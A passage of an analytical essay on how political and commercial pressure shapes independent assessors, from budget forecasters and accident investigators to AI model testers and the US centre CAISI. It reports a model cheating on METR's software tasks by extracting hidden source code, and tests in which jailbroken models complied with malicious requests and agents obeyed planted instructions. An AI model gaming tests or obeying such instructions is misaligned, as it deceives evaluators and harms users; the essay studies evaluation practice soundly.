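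The office is much less protected against the members of Congress who set its questions. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, points out that politicians have passed tax cuts with false expiry dates. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and the bill ends it after five years. The office has to report a ten-year cost of $500 billion, even if the bill's sponsors are telling voters that they will renew the cut, which would raise the cost to $1 trillion. The office has answered honestly, but the question was slanted, as it was when the policymaker kept asking only for signs of an alliance.

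### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Its board had equal numbers of members from each party and each house. The office could start a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if the director consulted the board first. The law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it relied on outside experts and other people's data.

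Congress wanted the Office of Technology Assessment to be independent of the president, but not of Congress itself. The office's second director, Russell Peterson, wanted to set a broad agenda of his own. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* reports that board members resented this bid for autonomy and that he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests.

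Under Gibbons the office still produced findings the executive disliked. In 1984 it published a sceptical study of the technology behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts the dispute that followed. The Heritage Foundation accused some of the staff of trying to discredit the plan and said the study had disclosed sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence office and the Los Alamos laboratory questioned its accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, the same objection critics had made to Team B's membership. The study has held up better than Team B's forecasts, since the United States never deployed the space-based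 beam weapons it examined.

Other complaints had more substance. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before it was finished. Some members also thought the office mainly served the few colleagues who sat on its board.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. The House did not formally appoint its members to the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, and in 1995 Congress ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said the staff had done good work but that other agencies could do the same. The Congressional Research Service thinks earlier complaints about bias and delay probably contributed to the closure. The board's party balance did not protect the office, because a simple majority in each house could end its funding.

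Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally has the power to issue subpoenas and the right to obtain data, but it has no budget, director or staff. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left out the money. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took over some of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The Office of Technology Assessment had produced about 750 publications in little more than two decades, although that total includes background papers and case studies.

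### Britain's statisticians and budget forecasters

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 moved the Office for National Statistics (ONS) from the control of Treasury ministers to that of a board, the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament. Ministers kept the power to make the rules on early access to figures. The board also challenges the misuse of official statistics by others. In September 2017 its chair, Sir David Norgrove, wrote publicly to Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, about his claim that Britain would take back control of £350 million a week after leaving the European Union. Norgrove called the claim "a clear misuse of official statistics", and Johnson rejected the criticism. The board can correct a politician in public, which intelligence agencies cannot do, but it has no power to make anyone accept the correction.

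The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced Britain's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010. Before that, the Chancellor, who runs the Treasury, was responsible for the forecasts used to judge his own plans. Frankel notes that the OBR also checks the Treasury's costings and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets. The OBR must take the government's stated policy as given and may not examine alternatives. Governments took advantage of this with fuel duty. From 2011 to 2025 their stated policy was usually that the duty would rise with inflation, so the forecasts included the revenue, but successive Chancellors then cancelled the increase.

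A government can also choose not to request a forecast. In September 2022 the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without one, although the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had offered to provide it. Government bond prices fell so sharply that the Bank of England had to step in. The missing forecast was only part of the cause, because pension funds' borrowing made the fall much worse. But investors knew that a forecast was normal and available, so they could draw conclusions from its absence. In 2024 Parliament required the Treasury to request a forecast before announcing any measures of that size, and allowed the OBR to produce one if the Treasury doesn't ask.

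### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds the probable causes of crashes and recommends ways to prevent others. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and relied on the department for money and administrative support. The department also regulates transport, so an investigator might have to conclude that its rules had contributed to a crash. In 1974 Congress separated the board from the department. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that no agency could do this work properly "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other" agency.

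NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2005) describes the board's "party system", in which manufacturers, airlines, unions and regulators help gather the facts about an accident but take no part in the analysis. The board needs manufacturers' help because they usually know their aircraft better than any government engineer does. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

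The board can't order anyone to follow its advice, but it says that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. This is the board's own count, and an investigator can raise such a figure by recommending things people were ready to do anyway. Still, it suggests that an assessor without regulatory power can have considerable influence when it investigates a crash that the public has seen.

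The U.S. Code gives the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board five-year terms, allows no more than three from one party, and lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, and the White House attributed the dismissal to performance. Brown's replacement, whom the Senate confirmed in February 2026, had managed safety at American Airlines, according to Reuters' *Todd Inman* (2026), so he knows the subject well but comes from an industry that the board investigates. In March 2026 Trump dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the board's public face after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. Inman said he had received no reason, as the Associated Press reported in *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump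 administration*.

Brown sued and lost at the end of October 2026. *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich found that Trump had broken the statute, but that it could not bind him after *Trump v. Slaughter*. She counted accident investigation among the board's executive functions, which weakens the case for protecting the leaders of a body that only tests and reports. It does not defeat that case, because she also relied on the board's power to issue binding regulations and its help to law enforcement.

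### Whether governments forecast too hopefully

Budget forecasts allow a better test of independence than crash reports do, because they can eventually be checked against actual figures. Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments were too optimistic about both the budget and the economy.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too hopeful by (% of GDP) | Growth too hopeful by (percentage points) | Budget error that the growth error would explain (% of GDP) |
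|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Three | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The last column is a rough calculation from Frankel's estimate that each percentage point of unexpected growth improves the budget by about half a percent of GDP. It suggests that an outside body supplying only the growth forecast could remove most, but not all, of the error. Some of the rest probably comes from governments that plan spending cuts and then don't make them.

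Bias was worse when the economy was above its long-run trend, particularly in euro countries, whose governments had promised to keep deficits below 3% of GDP. For every 1% that output was above trend, these countries' two-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about another 0.5% of GDP. This fits Rovner's account of why leaders press their assessors. A deficit limit is a public commitment, and a finance minister can meet it on paper by changing the forecast, which is much easier than raising taxes.

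Some of the measured bias may be bad luck, because many of the European three-year series cover only 2001 to 2009 and so end in a financial crisis that private forecasters also missed. Comparing different forecasters of the same economy is more informative. Frankel cites Frendreis and Tatalovich, who found that the White House's budget office was less accurate on growth, inflation and unemployment than either CBO or the Federal Reserve. He also cites a study of Japan in which the government's growth forecasts, made 16 months ahead, were 0.7 points too high and less accurate than private ones.

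His most striking American example is weaker evidence. In 2001 the White House predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, and the outlook soon became a deficit of about the same size. But CBO had projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion that January. Both had assumed that the boom in tax receipts would last, and rules about who appoints forecasters can't correct an error that all forecasters are making.

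### Chile's panels and the later evidence

Frankel's proposed remedy comes from Chile, whose government depends heavily on copper revenue. Since 2000 the government has had to set a target for the budget after adjusting for the state of the economy and the copper price. Two panels of outside experts judge how far output is from its trend and what copper will be worth in the medium term. Ministers still decide taxes and spending, but they can't declare that a temporary boom is permanent. When copper prices soared between 2003 and 2008, the government saved most of the money, so it had ample savings to spend in the 2009 recession.

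Chile's one-year-ahead forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance. Frankel credits the institutions created in 2000, but these averages cover 1977 to 2009, so 23 of the 33 years came before the reform, 13 of them under military rule. The panels cannot explain forecasts made before they existed. Chile's saving during the copper boom is better evidence for them. A forecast that is far too pessimistic is not neutral either, since a finance ministry can use it to resist spending that the country could afford.

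Later studies cover many more watchdogs. In 2013 Frankel and Jesse Schreger reported that forecasts were less biased in euro countries where an independent institution supplied them. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in 2019 that countries with fiscal councils (independent budget watchdogs) had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and followed their fiscal rules more often.

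Governments that accept a watchdog may already have been more careful than others, which could produce such results even if watchdogs had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 20 countries, ten have careful governments, whose forecasts are too optimistic by 0.5% of GDP, and ten have careless ones, whose forecasts are too optimistic by 1.5%. Eight of the careful governments and two of the careless ones set up a watchdog, and none of the watchdogs changes the forecasts. The average error is then 0.7% in countries with a watchdog and 1.3% in the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that watchdogs cut the bias nearly in half.

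Comparing each country with its own past removes this problem, but governments often create a council after an embarrassing crisis, and forecasts tend to improve after an unusually bad spell whether or not anything has changed. Europe came a little closer to an experiment in 2013, when the European Union required every euro country, including those with reluctant governments, to base its budget on forecasts that an independent body had produced or endorsed. But governments could still choose how strong to make their councils, and the rule came in just as the economy began to recover, when any forecaster would have started to look better.

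The comparisons within a single country are harder to explain away, because the White House and CBO were forecasting the same economy. Together with the European results, they make it likely that independence reduces bias somewhat, but they don't show by how much.

### British failures in 2025

Britain's two independent bodies both had problems in 2025 that did not begin with pressure from ministers. The ONS's Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, had been losing respondents for years. By 2023 fewer than one in five of the households it approached took part, and the ONS stopped publishing the survey's main estimates for several months. In 2025 the ONS also found errors in its trade and producer price figures, and it overstated April's inflation rate by 0.1 percentage points because a government department had supplied wrong data on vehicle tax.

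Sir Ian Diamond, the National Statistician, resigned that May, citing his health. In June Sir Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, blamed most of the problems on the office's leadership in a review commissioned jointly by the government and the Statistics Authority. He found that the leadership had favoured new projects over core statistics and had been slow to hear bad news from staff. The government and the Authority then split Diamond's job, so that one person now runs the ONS and another is National Statistician.

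Distance from ministers probably made this failure last longer. A minister who ran the ONS would have faced questions in Parliament about the survey and had both the motive and the power to replace the office's managers. The board had the power, but it was also responsible for the office's performance, so it had less reason to publicize the problem. But everyone could see what had gone wrong, and Devereux's criticisms were about management. Nobody had to wonder whether the government had wanted a lower unemployment rate, as people did in Argentina.

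On 26 November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) uploaded its forecast to a web address that outsiders could guess, and journalists found it about 40 minutes before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began presenting her budget. An inquiry led by the OBR's non-executive members called this the worst failure in the OBR's history and found that somebody had also accessed the previous forecast before its release. Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned on 1 December.

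Three days before Hughes resigned, Parliament published a letter from him that embarrassed Reeves. She had spent weeks preparing voters for tax rises and had stressed that the forecasts were getting worse. The letter showed that by 31 October the OBR had told the Treasury she was on course to meet her main target with £4.2 billion to spare. She answered, reasonably, that this margin was too small to be safe, but voters could not have weighed that argument without the figure. The leak was serious enough to explain Hughes's resignation by itself, but the OBR still lost its chair in the same week that it had corrected the government's account of its forecasts.

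The same budget reduced the OBR's formal assessments of the government against its fiscal targets to one a year from 2026, though the OBR still produces two forecasts a year. The International Monetary Fund had suggested a similar reform, because a small revision in a spring forecast could push a Chancellor into hasty tax or spending changes. The reform may well lead to steadier policy, but it also shows that a government with a parliamentary majority can change what its watchdog has to report without altering the watchdog's staff or forecasts.

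## Where a test of an AI model leaves room for pressure

The result of an AI model test can rarely be checked against later events, the way a budget forecast can be checked against the actual deficit. If no attack on a power grid follows, testers who called a model dangerous may still have been right, because its safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to use it that way. Testers also have to choose much of their method, because they have no settled formula like the one behind the monthly jobs figures.

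Competent testers can differ on at least eight choices in a pre-deployment evaluation.

| Choice | Often gives a milder result | Often gives a more alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers to test | Those the developer already guards against | Those nobody has examined |
| Model version | An early one | The last one before release |
| Safeguards | On, as ordinary users will find them | Off, as for someone who has got round them |
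| Elicitation | Standard prompts, small computing budget | Tuned prompts, extra tools, large budget |
| Attempts | Share of single attempts that succeed | At least one success in many attempts |
| Comparison | Leading experts, or models already on sale | Novices with a search engine |
| Threshold for concern | Reliable success | Any success |
| Summary sentence | "Failed in most attempts" | "First model to succeed" |

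A tester could defend almost any of these options. An official who wants a mild verdict only has to get the testers to choose from the middle column each time, and every number in the report will still be correct.

### How far one choice can move a result

Elicitation probably leaves the most room for pressure. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft" and cites research in which better elicitation improved a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing setup if it doesn't describe the elicitation.

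The computing budget is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. A model reads and writes text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap how many it may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AISI, estimated that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With a cap of 50 million, the estimate rose to tasks that take about 14 hours.

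UK AISI has a good reason to keep using the lower cap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap makes new models comparable with old ones, and that without it the latest models succeed too often to calculate the figure. The post also says that the cap understates what models can do. A minister who wanted reassurance could quote the lower figure without that caveat.

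Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the length of task it could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust.

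The same decision had mattered much less for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR put that model at 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success. A scoring rule can therefore decide the assessment of one model even if it mattered much less for an earlier one.

Rechecking only some of a model's attempts can also bias the result. METR reviewed many of the earlier model's failed attempts and found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR warned that the procedure was highly biased because it examined only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, and testers have misjudged a tenth of the successes and a tenth of the failures. Rechecking only the failures raises the score to 55, rechecking only the successes lowers it to 45,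 and rechecking everything leaves it at 50. An official can therefore move the score by asking testers to recheck only the successes or only the failures, much as Pillar's managers sent unwelcome drafts back more often.

The choice of which dangers to test and which comparisons to make matters even when nobody disputes the scoring. METR stated in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it had not covered misuse or biological weapons, but someone who hears only that testers found low risk may assume that they looked at everything. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Few people with a PhD want to build a weapon, so a test of how much a model helps a novice, compared with an internet search, would measure the danger better. The result could be alarming or reassuring.

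### One result, several headlines

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it solves the task at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. One tester can honestly report 10% and another 65%. If the threshold for concern is 50%, only the second result exceeds it.

The better figure depends on the attacker. Someone who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so 65% is closer to the real danger. A hacker whose first failure sets off an alarm gets only one attempt. A novice who asks for a pathogen recipe ten times but cannot tell which answer is correct also has, in effect, one attempt. Testers can choose the figure before they start by deciding which attacker they have in mind.

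A model with a 10% success rate on a task fails ten attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a tester who reports after ten failures that the model "could not complete" the task may be wrong.

UK AISI tests whether AI models can attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens for each. In May it reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

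Ten attempts leave a lot of doubt about a model's success rate. The exact 95% interval for three successes runs from the low rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time to the high rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

| Version | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap heavily, and two equally capable versions would produce results at least this far apart about 37% of the time. The May version probably was better, since it also completed a second simulated network that the April version had failed to complete. But these twenty attempts are far too few to support an announcement that the model's success rate had doubled in a month.

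With so few attempts, readers' impression of the result depends a lot on the wording. The April model can accurately be described as the first to take over the whole network, or as having failed seven times out of ten. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* used the alarming description in its headline, while UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model had finished "only in a minority of attempts".

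AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* said that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network. An official could shorten this summary to "can attack company networks" or to "not shown to threaten well-defended networks" without writing anything false.

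Even at a 7% success rate, the low end of the interval, an attacker with ten independent attempts at this network would have about an even chance of completing the attack. The phrase "only a minority of attempts" is therefore little reassurance about an attacker who can retry.

### What testers need from developers

Most testers of AI models have to ask for access from the firm whose product they are judging, whereas a statistical office can require firms to hand over data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model may lose access to it.

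Testers also have little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days. It found that CAISI and UK AISI get deeper access than most testers, but that evaluators in general depend on the companies' goodwill. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access for "up to" 30 days before release; an earlier draft said 90. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, called the change "a game changer" because firms could comply without delaying their releases. The order also gives firms considerable influence over which models it covers. A short deadline favours the middle column of the table, since testers who run out of time will have tried fewer prompts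 and smaller budgets.

Testers also rely on developers for facts they cannot check. In its verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, but stated that it had not verified this. If a developer kept such a technique to itself, the model would look weaker than it was, and testers could not tell from the results. Brundage and colleagues add that providers sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy, without telling the testers.

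Confidentiality terms affect publication, the last step of a test. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about trade secrets. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR, a private body, was unusually frank about these terms. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms of such contracts, so readers of most evaluations cannot tell whether the developer had a veto.

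Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one or could earn more by joining one. CAISI briefly had a director in spring 2026 who came from Anthropic. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, while one who left on bad terms may be too harsh. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. Such periods would help, but a testing body that bars developers' recent employees loses the people who best know a model's weaknesses, and one that bars its own staff from joining developers will find it harder to recruit.

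### When the executive and the firms want the same result

A developer's influence and an executive's can reinforce each other. The US Commerce Department promotes American industry and also runs CAISI, which needs that industry's cooperation. A harsh report on an American model could embarrass the department and lead the developer to deny CAISI access to its next model. In May 2026 the department announced that new versions of CAISI's access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflected the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither influence protects a foreign developer, which matters when interpreting CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

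In the earlier example of a body that tests 1,000 models, a model that was honestly cleared still had a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the department's wishes turn a quarter of adverse findings into clearances, and the firms' influence turns a quarter of the rest. About 44% of adverse findings then become clearances, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises to 11.6%. This can happen without coordination, because the department and the firms may each believe they are only correcting testers who worry too much.

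Critics quoted by the Associated Press in November 2026 feared that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry, but they cited no finding that had been changed. Senator Mark Warner had raised the opposite danger in June, when he told CyberScoop that he would watch for an administration using the tests to press firms into changing their products for partisan ends. Testers might then make every judgement call against a firm that was out of favour with the president.

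Firms can also defend the testers. In 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It had good commercial reasons to do so, because an official clearance helps a developer only if customers believe it. For much the same reason, a leader can gain from a body he cannot pressure. A developer also has its own test results, so it can publicly contradict a government report that exaggerates a danger, and it can withdraw from a voluntary scheme that officials are abusing.

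Developers are an unreliable defence against pressure from the executive, because they can withdraw from an honest test as easily as from a biased one. They also have no reason to contradict a report that makes their model look safer than it is, so they are a useful check only when the executive presses for alarming findings.

### Making the choices before the results

The main remedy is to make testers commit to a method before they know the result. A tester who can choose among three token budgets, two scoring rules, two comparison groups, and safeguards on or off can get 24 different results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that trying one more setup costs almost nothing, so researchers can keep searching, knowingly or not, until they get the result they want. Its template requires researchers to record the exact model, settings and prompts in advance, and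 to disclose any pilot tests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, applies the same idea to the threshold for concern. Testers state beforehand what score would show that a model has a dangerous ability and what score would show that it lacks one. For example, a model that fails a very easy test is probably weak in that field, but passing the test proves little. Scores between the two thresholds are inconclusive, and an official cannot later describe them as a pass.

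Elicitation is hard to fix in advance because testers improve their prompts by trying them out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that includes CAISI and UK AISI, addresses this in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance by dividing the tasks. Testers explore with a handful, tune their methods on roughly 70 to 80% of them, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. This stops them from adjusting the method until the final score suits them, but it leaves fewer tasks to measure with. If a set of 100 tasks leaves 25 for the final test and the model solves 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 21% to 61%.

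Test plans also need to allow for surprises. METR could not have known how much GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat. It applied its usual rule and also reported the results under the other rules, so readers could judge how much the choice of rule mattered.

A minimum standard of elicitation would stop testers from finding a model harmless after barely trying to draw out its capabilities. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which involve raising the token limit until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a body that could afford only 10 million would have reported that none could do it. An executive can therefore get milder findings by underfunding its testers, without ever discussing the findings with them. Testers can expose this by publishing results at several token budgets, which shows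 whether the score was still rising at the largest budget they could afford.

Testers should also keep the full record of each attempt. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails, although only the failed attempt suggests that the model lacks the ability. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI, shows how to search the records for refusals. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) extends the record to everything the model worked with, including its tools and instructions. Some records will be too dangerous to publish, but an inspector with the right clearance could still use them to rescore a test.

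A second team can repeat the test. The American and British bodies have already tested models jointly before release, according to a list of CAISI's work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two governments are unlikely to press for the same wording, though both teams depend on the same developers. The teams would be a better check if each wrote down its verdict before seeing the other's. The international network is not neutral, since NIST (2026) says CAISI will use it to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

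None of this helps if the developer withholds what the testers need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights by contract, so that a developer cannot easily restrict access once a review starts to find problems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends laws that require companies to share the necessary information and let testers report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. A developer could then no longer pass by withholding information, though under a voluntary scheme it could still refuse the test.

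The published standards are voluntary too, and they offer the least guidance where testers have the most discretion. According to the network's guidance, many of its practices also suit tests of AI agents, such as The Last Ones, but the problems specific to those tests are left to other documents. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, so it sets no rule for the summary sentence. A testing body could partly fill this gap itself by adopting a fixed form for the sentence, such as "three successes in ten attempts, 100 million tokens each, no active defenders". An official could still quote only part of it, but reporters would be able to see the rest.

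## The US government's AI testing centre

CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models, has had three heads since April 2026, and by November it had stopped publishing its research. Reporters learned of the White House's part in this mostly from anonymous sources, some of whom may have taken sides in a dispute over who controls the centre. The table separates what outsiders can check from what depends on these sources.

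| 2026 | What outsiders can check | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns leaves within days of becoming director, and Chris Fall replaces him | The White House made Burns resign because he had worked for Anthropic |
| May | An announcement of testing agreements disappears from the website | White House officials ordered its removal |
| June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing | Officials ask the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models |
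| June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks | The centre's tests have little effect on the decision |
| July | The centre publishes an assessment of a Chinese model; Fall resigns three days later | Fall's appointment was always temporary |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the reports have stopped | None |
| October | The centre has a new name | The White House plans to take over three of its senior officials |
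| November | The centre still has no permanent head | Its officials have to report informally to a White House office |

### Its instructions and its money

In late 2024, about a year after it was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, the centre published the results of tests on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It ran the tests with its British counterpart before the models were released.

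Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the centre in June 2025. He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long, and said they would no longer hold innovators back. The new name left out the word "safety", but the centre continued to test for national security risks.

The following month, the president's AI Action Plan gave the centre two tasks. The first was to assess the dangers of the most advanced models in partnership with their developers. The second was to study Chinese models for signs of Communist Party talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate", publish the results. The plan included no similar instruction to publish the work with developers. The centre's instructions on reporting therefore differed for foreign and domestic models about a year before anyone asked it to stop publishing.

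The centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, although researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people, which the centre doesn't test. Its parent institute, NIST, also adopted the term, using *Super intelligence* as the title of a topic page that it first published in 2017 and last changed on 30 September 2026. The new label doesn't change test results, but it shows how quickly a technical institute can adopt a president's vocabulary.

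Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. Executive officials decide who receives money from the fund, so they control about a third of the centre's income for the year. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, gets most of its money from a foundation interested in AI risk, and the article argues for a stronger centre. Transformer's figure is consistent with the Associated Press's, since both imply that the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million.

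### The reports on Chinese models

The centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, at the end of September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, through 19 sets of tests. Some of the tests were public, and the centre had built others with universities and other federal agencies. Its summary reported that:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
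- One American model cost 35% less, on average, to reach a similar level of performance.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their work.
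- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim is broader than the results. A 20% lead in the two fields with the widest gap is substantial, but few people would call it dominance. Readers could at least see that the words were his, whereas Blair's foreword to the Iraq dossier relied on the authority of the committee behind it.

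The summary is also open to criticism. It says that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but bases this on a comparison with only one American model. It gives the result on planted instructions only as a multiple, which could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company choosing a model would want to know which. The test of political narratives used claims favoured by Beijing, so American models were unlikely to do badly on it, and nobody asked the centre to run an equivalent test with claims favoured by Washington.

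Eric Hartford, a developer who works on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, objected that the evaluation had found no hidden code or data theft and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a foreign threat. His objection is fair about spying, but a company whose AI agent obeys an attacker's email has a real problem even if no government planned it. The evaluation also avoided the worst fault of a one-sided inquiry by putting American models through the same tests.

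The centre evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, followed on 17 July. It runs to 21 pages, and CAISI (2026) states that it draws on the centre's own tests and on results that Z.ai had reported about itself. It includes a chart comparing the best American and Chinese models over time, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A lead of d points therefore multiplies the odds by

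10^(d/400).

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 100 points ahead has a 64% chance and a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. A reader who looks only at the gap between two lines on the chart could easily mistake a modest lead for an enormous one. The assessment gives this conversion, shows 95% confidence intervals and explains its method in appendices. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates models, but that criticism is too harsh on this assessment.

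The centre's evaluation of GLM-5.2 included a result that would not have helped an official seeking to criticise the model. NIST found that it may resist jailbreaks and planted instructions better than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested. The summary adds that this offers limited protection, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards. The same caveat applies to DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate, because a determined attacker could have made any open-weight model, including American ones, comply close to 100% of the time.

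### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time, and some officials told reporters that he was removed because of it.

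It is reasonable to object to appointing someone to test his former employer's products, but barring him from tests of Anthropic's models would have met that objection. The centre does employ people from the industry. According to Transformer, its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, which tries to make models do what their developers intend. His case is not quite the same, because he had left OpenAI years earlier.

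Burns was removed before he had time to produce an unwelcome finding, unlike the officials dismissed from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Intelligence Council. His removal showed assessors that they could lose their jobs because of where they had worked, as well as for what they reported. It probably shrank an already small pool of recruits. It may also have made the remaining staff wary of looking too friendly to Anthropic when they tested its models two months later.

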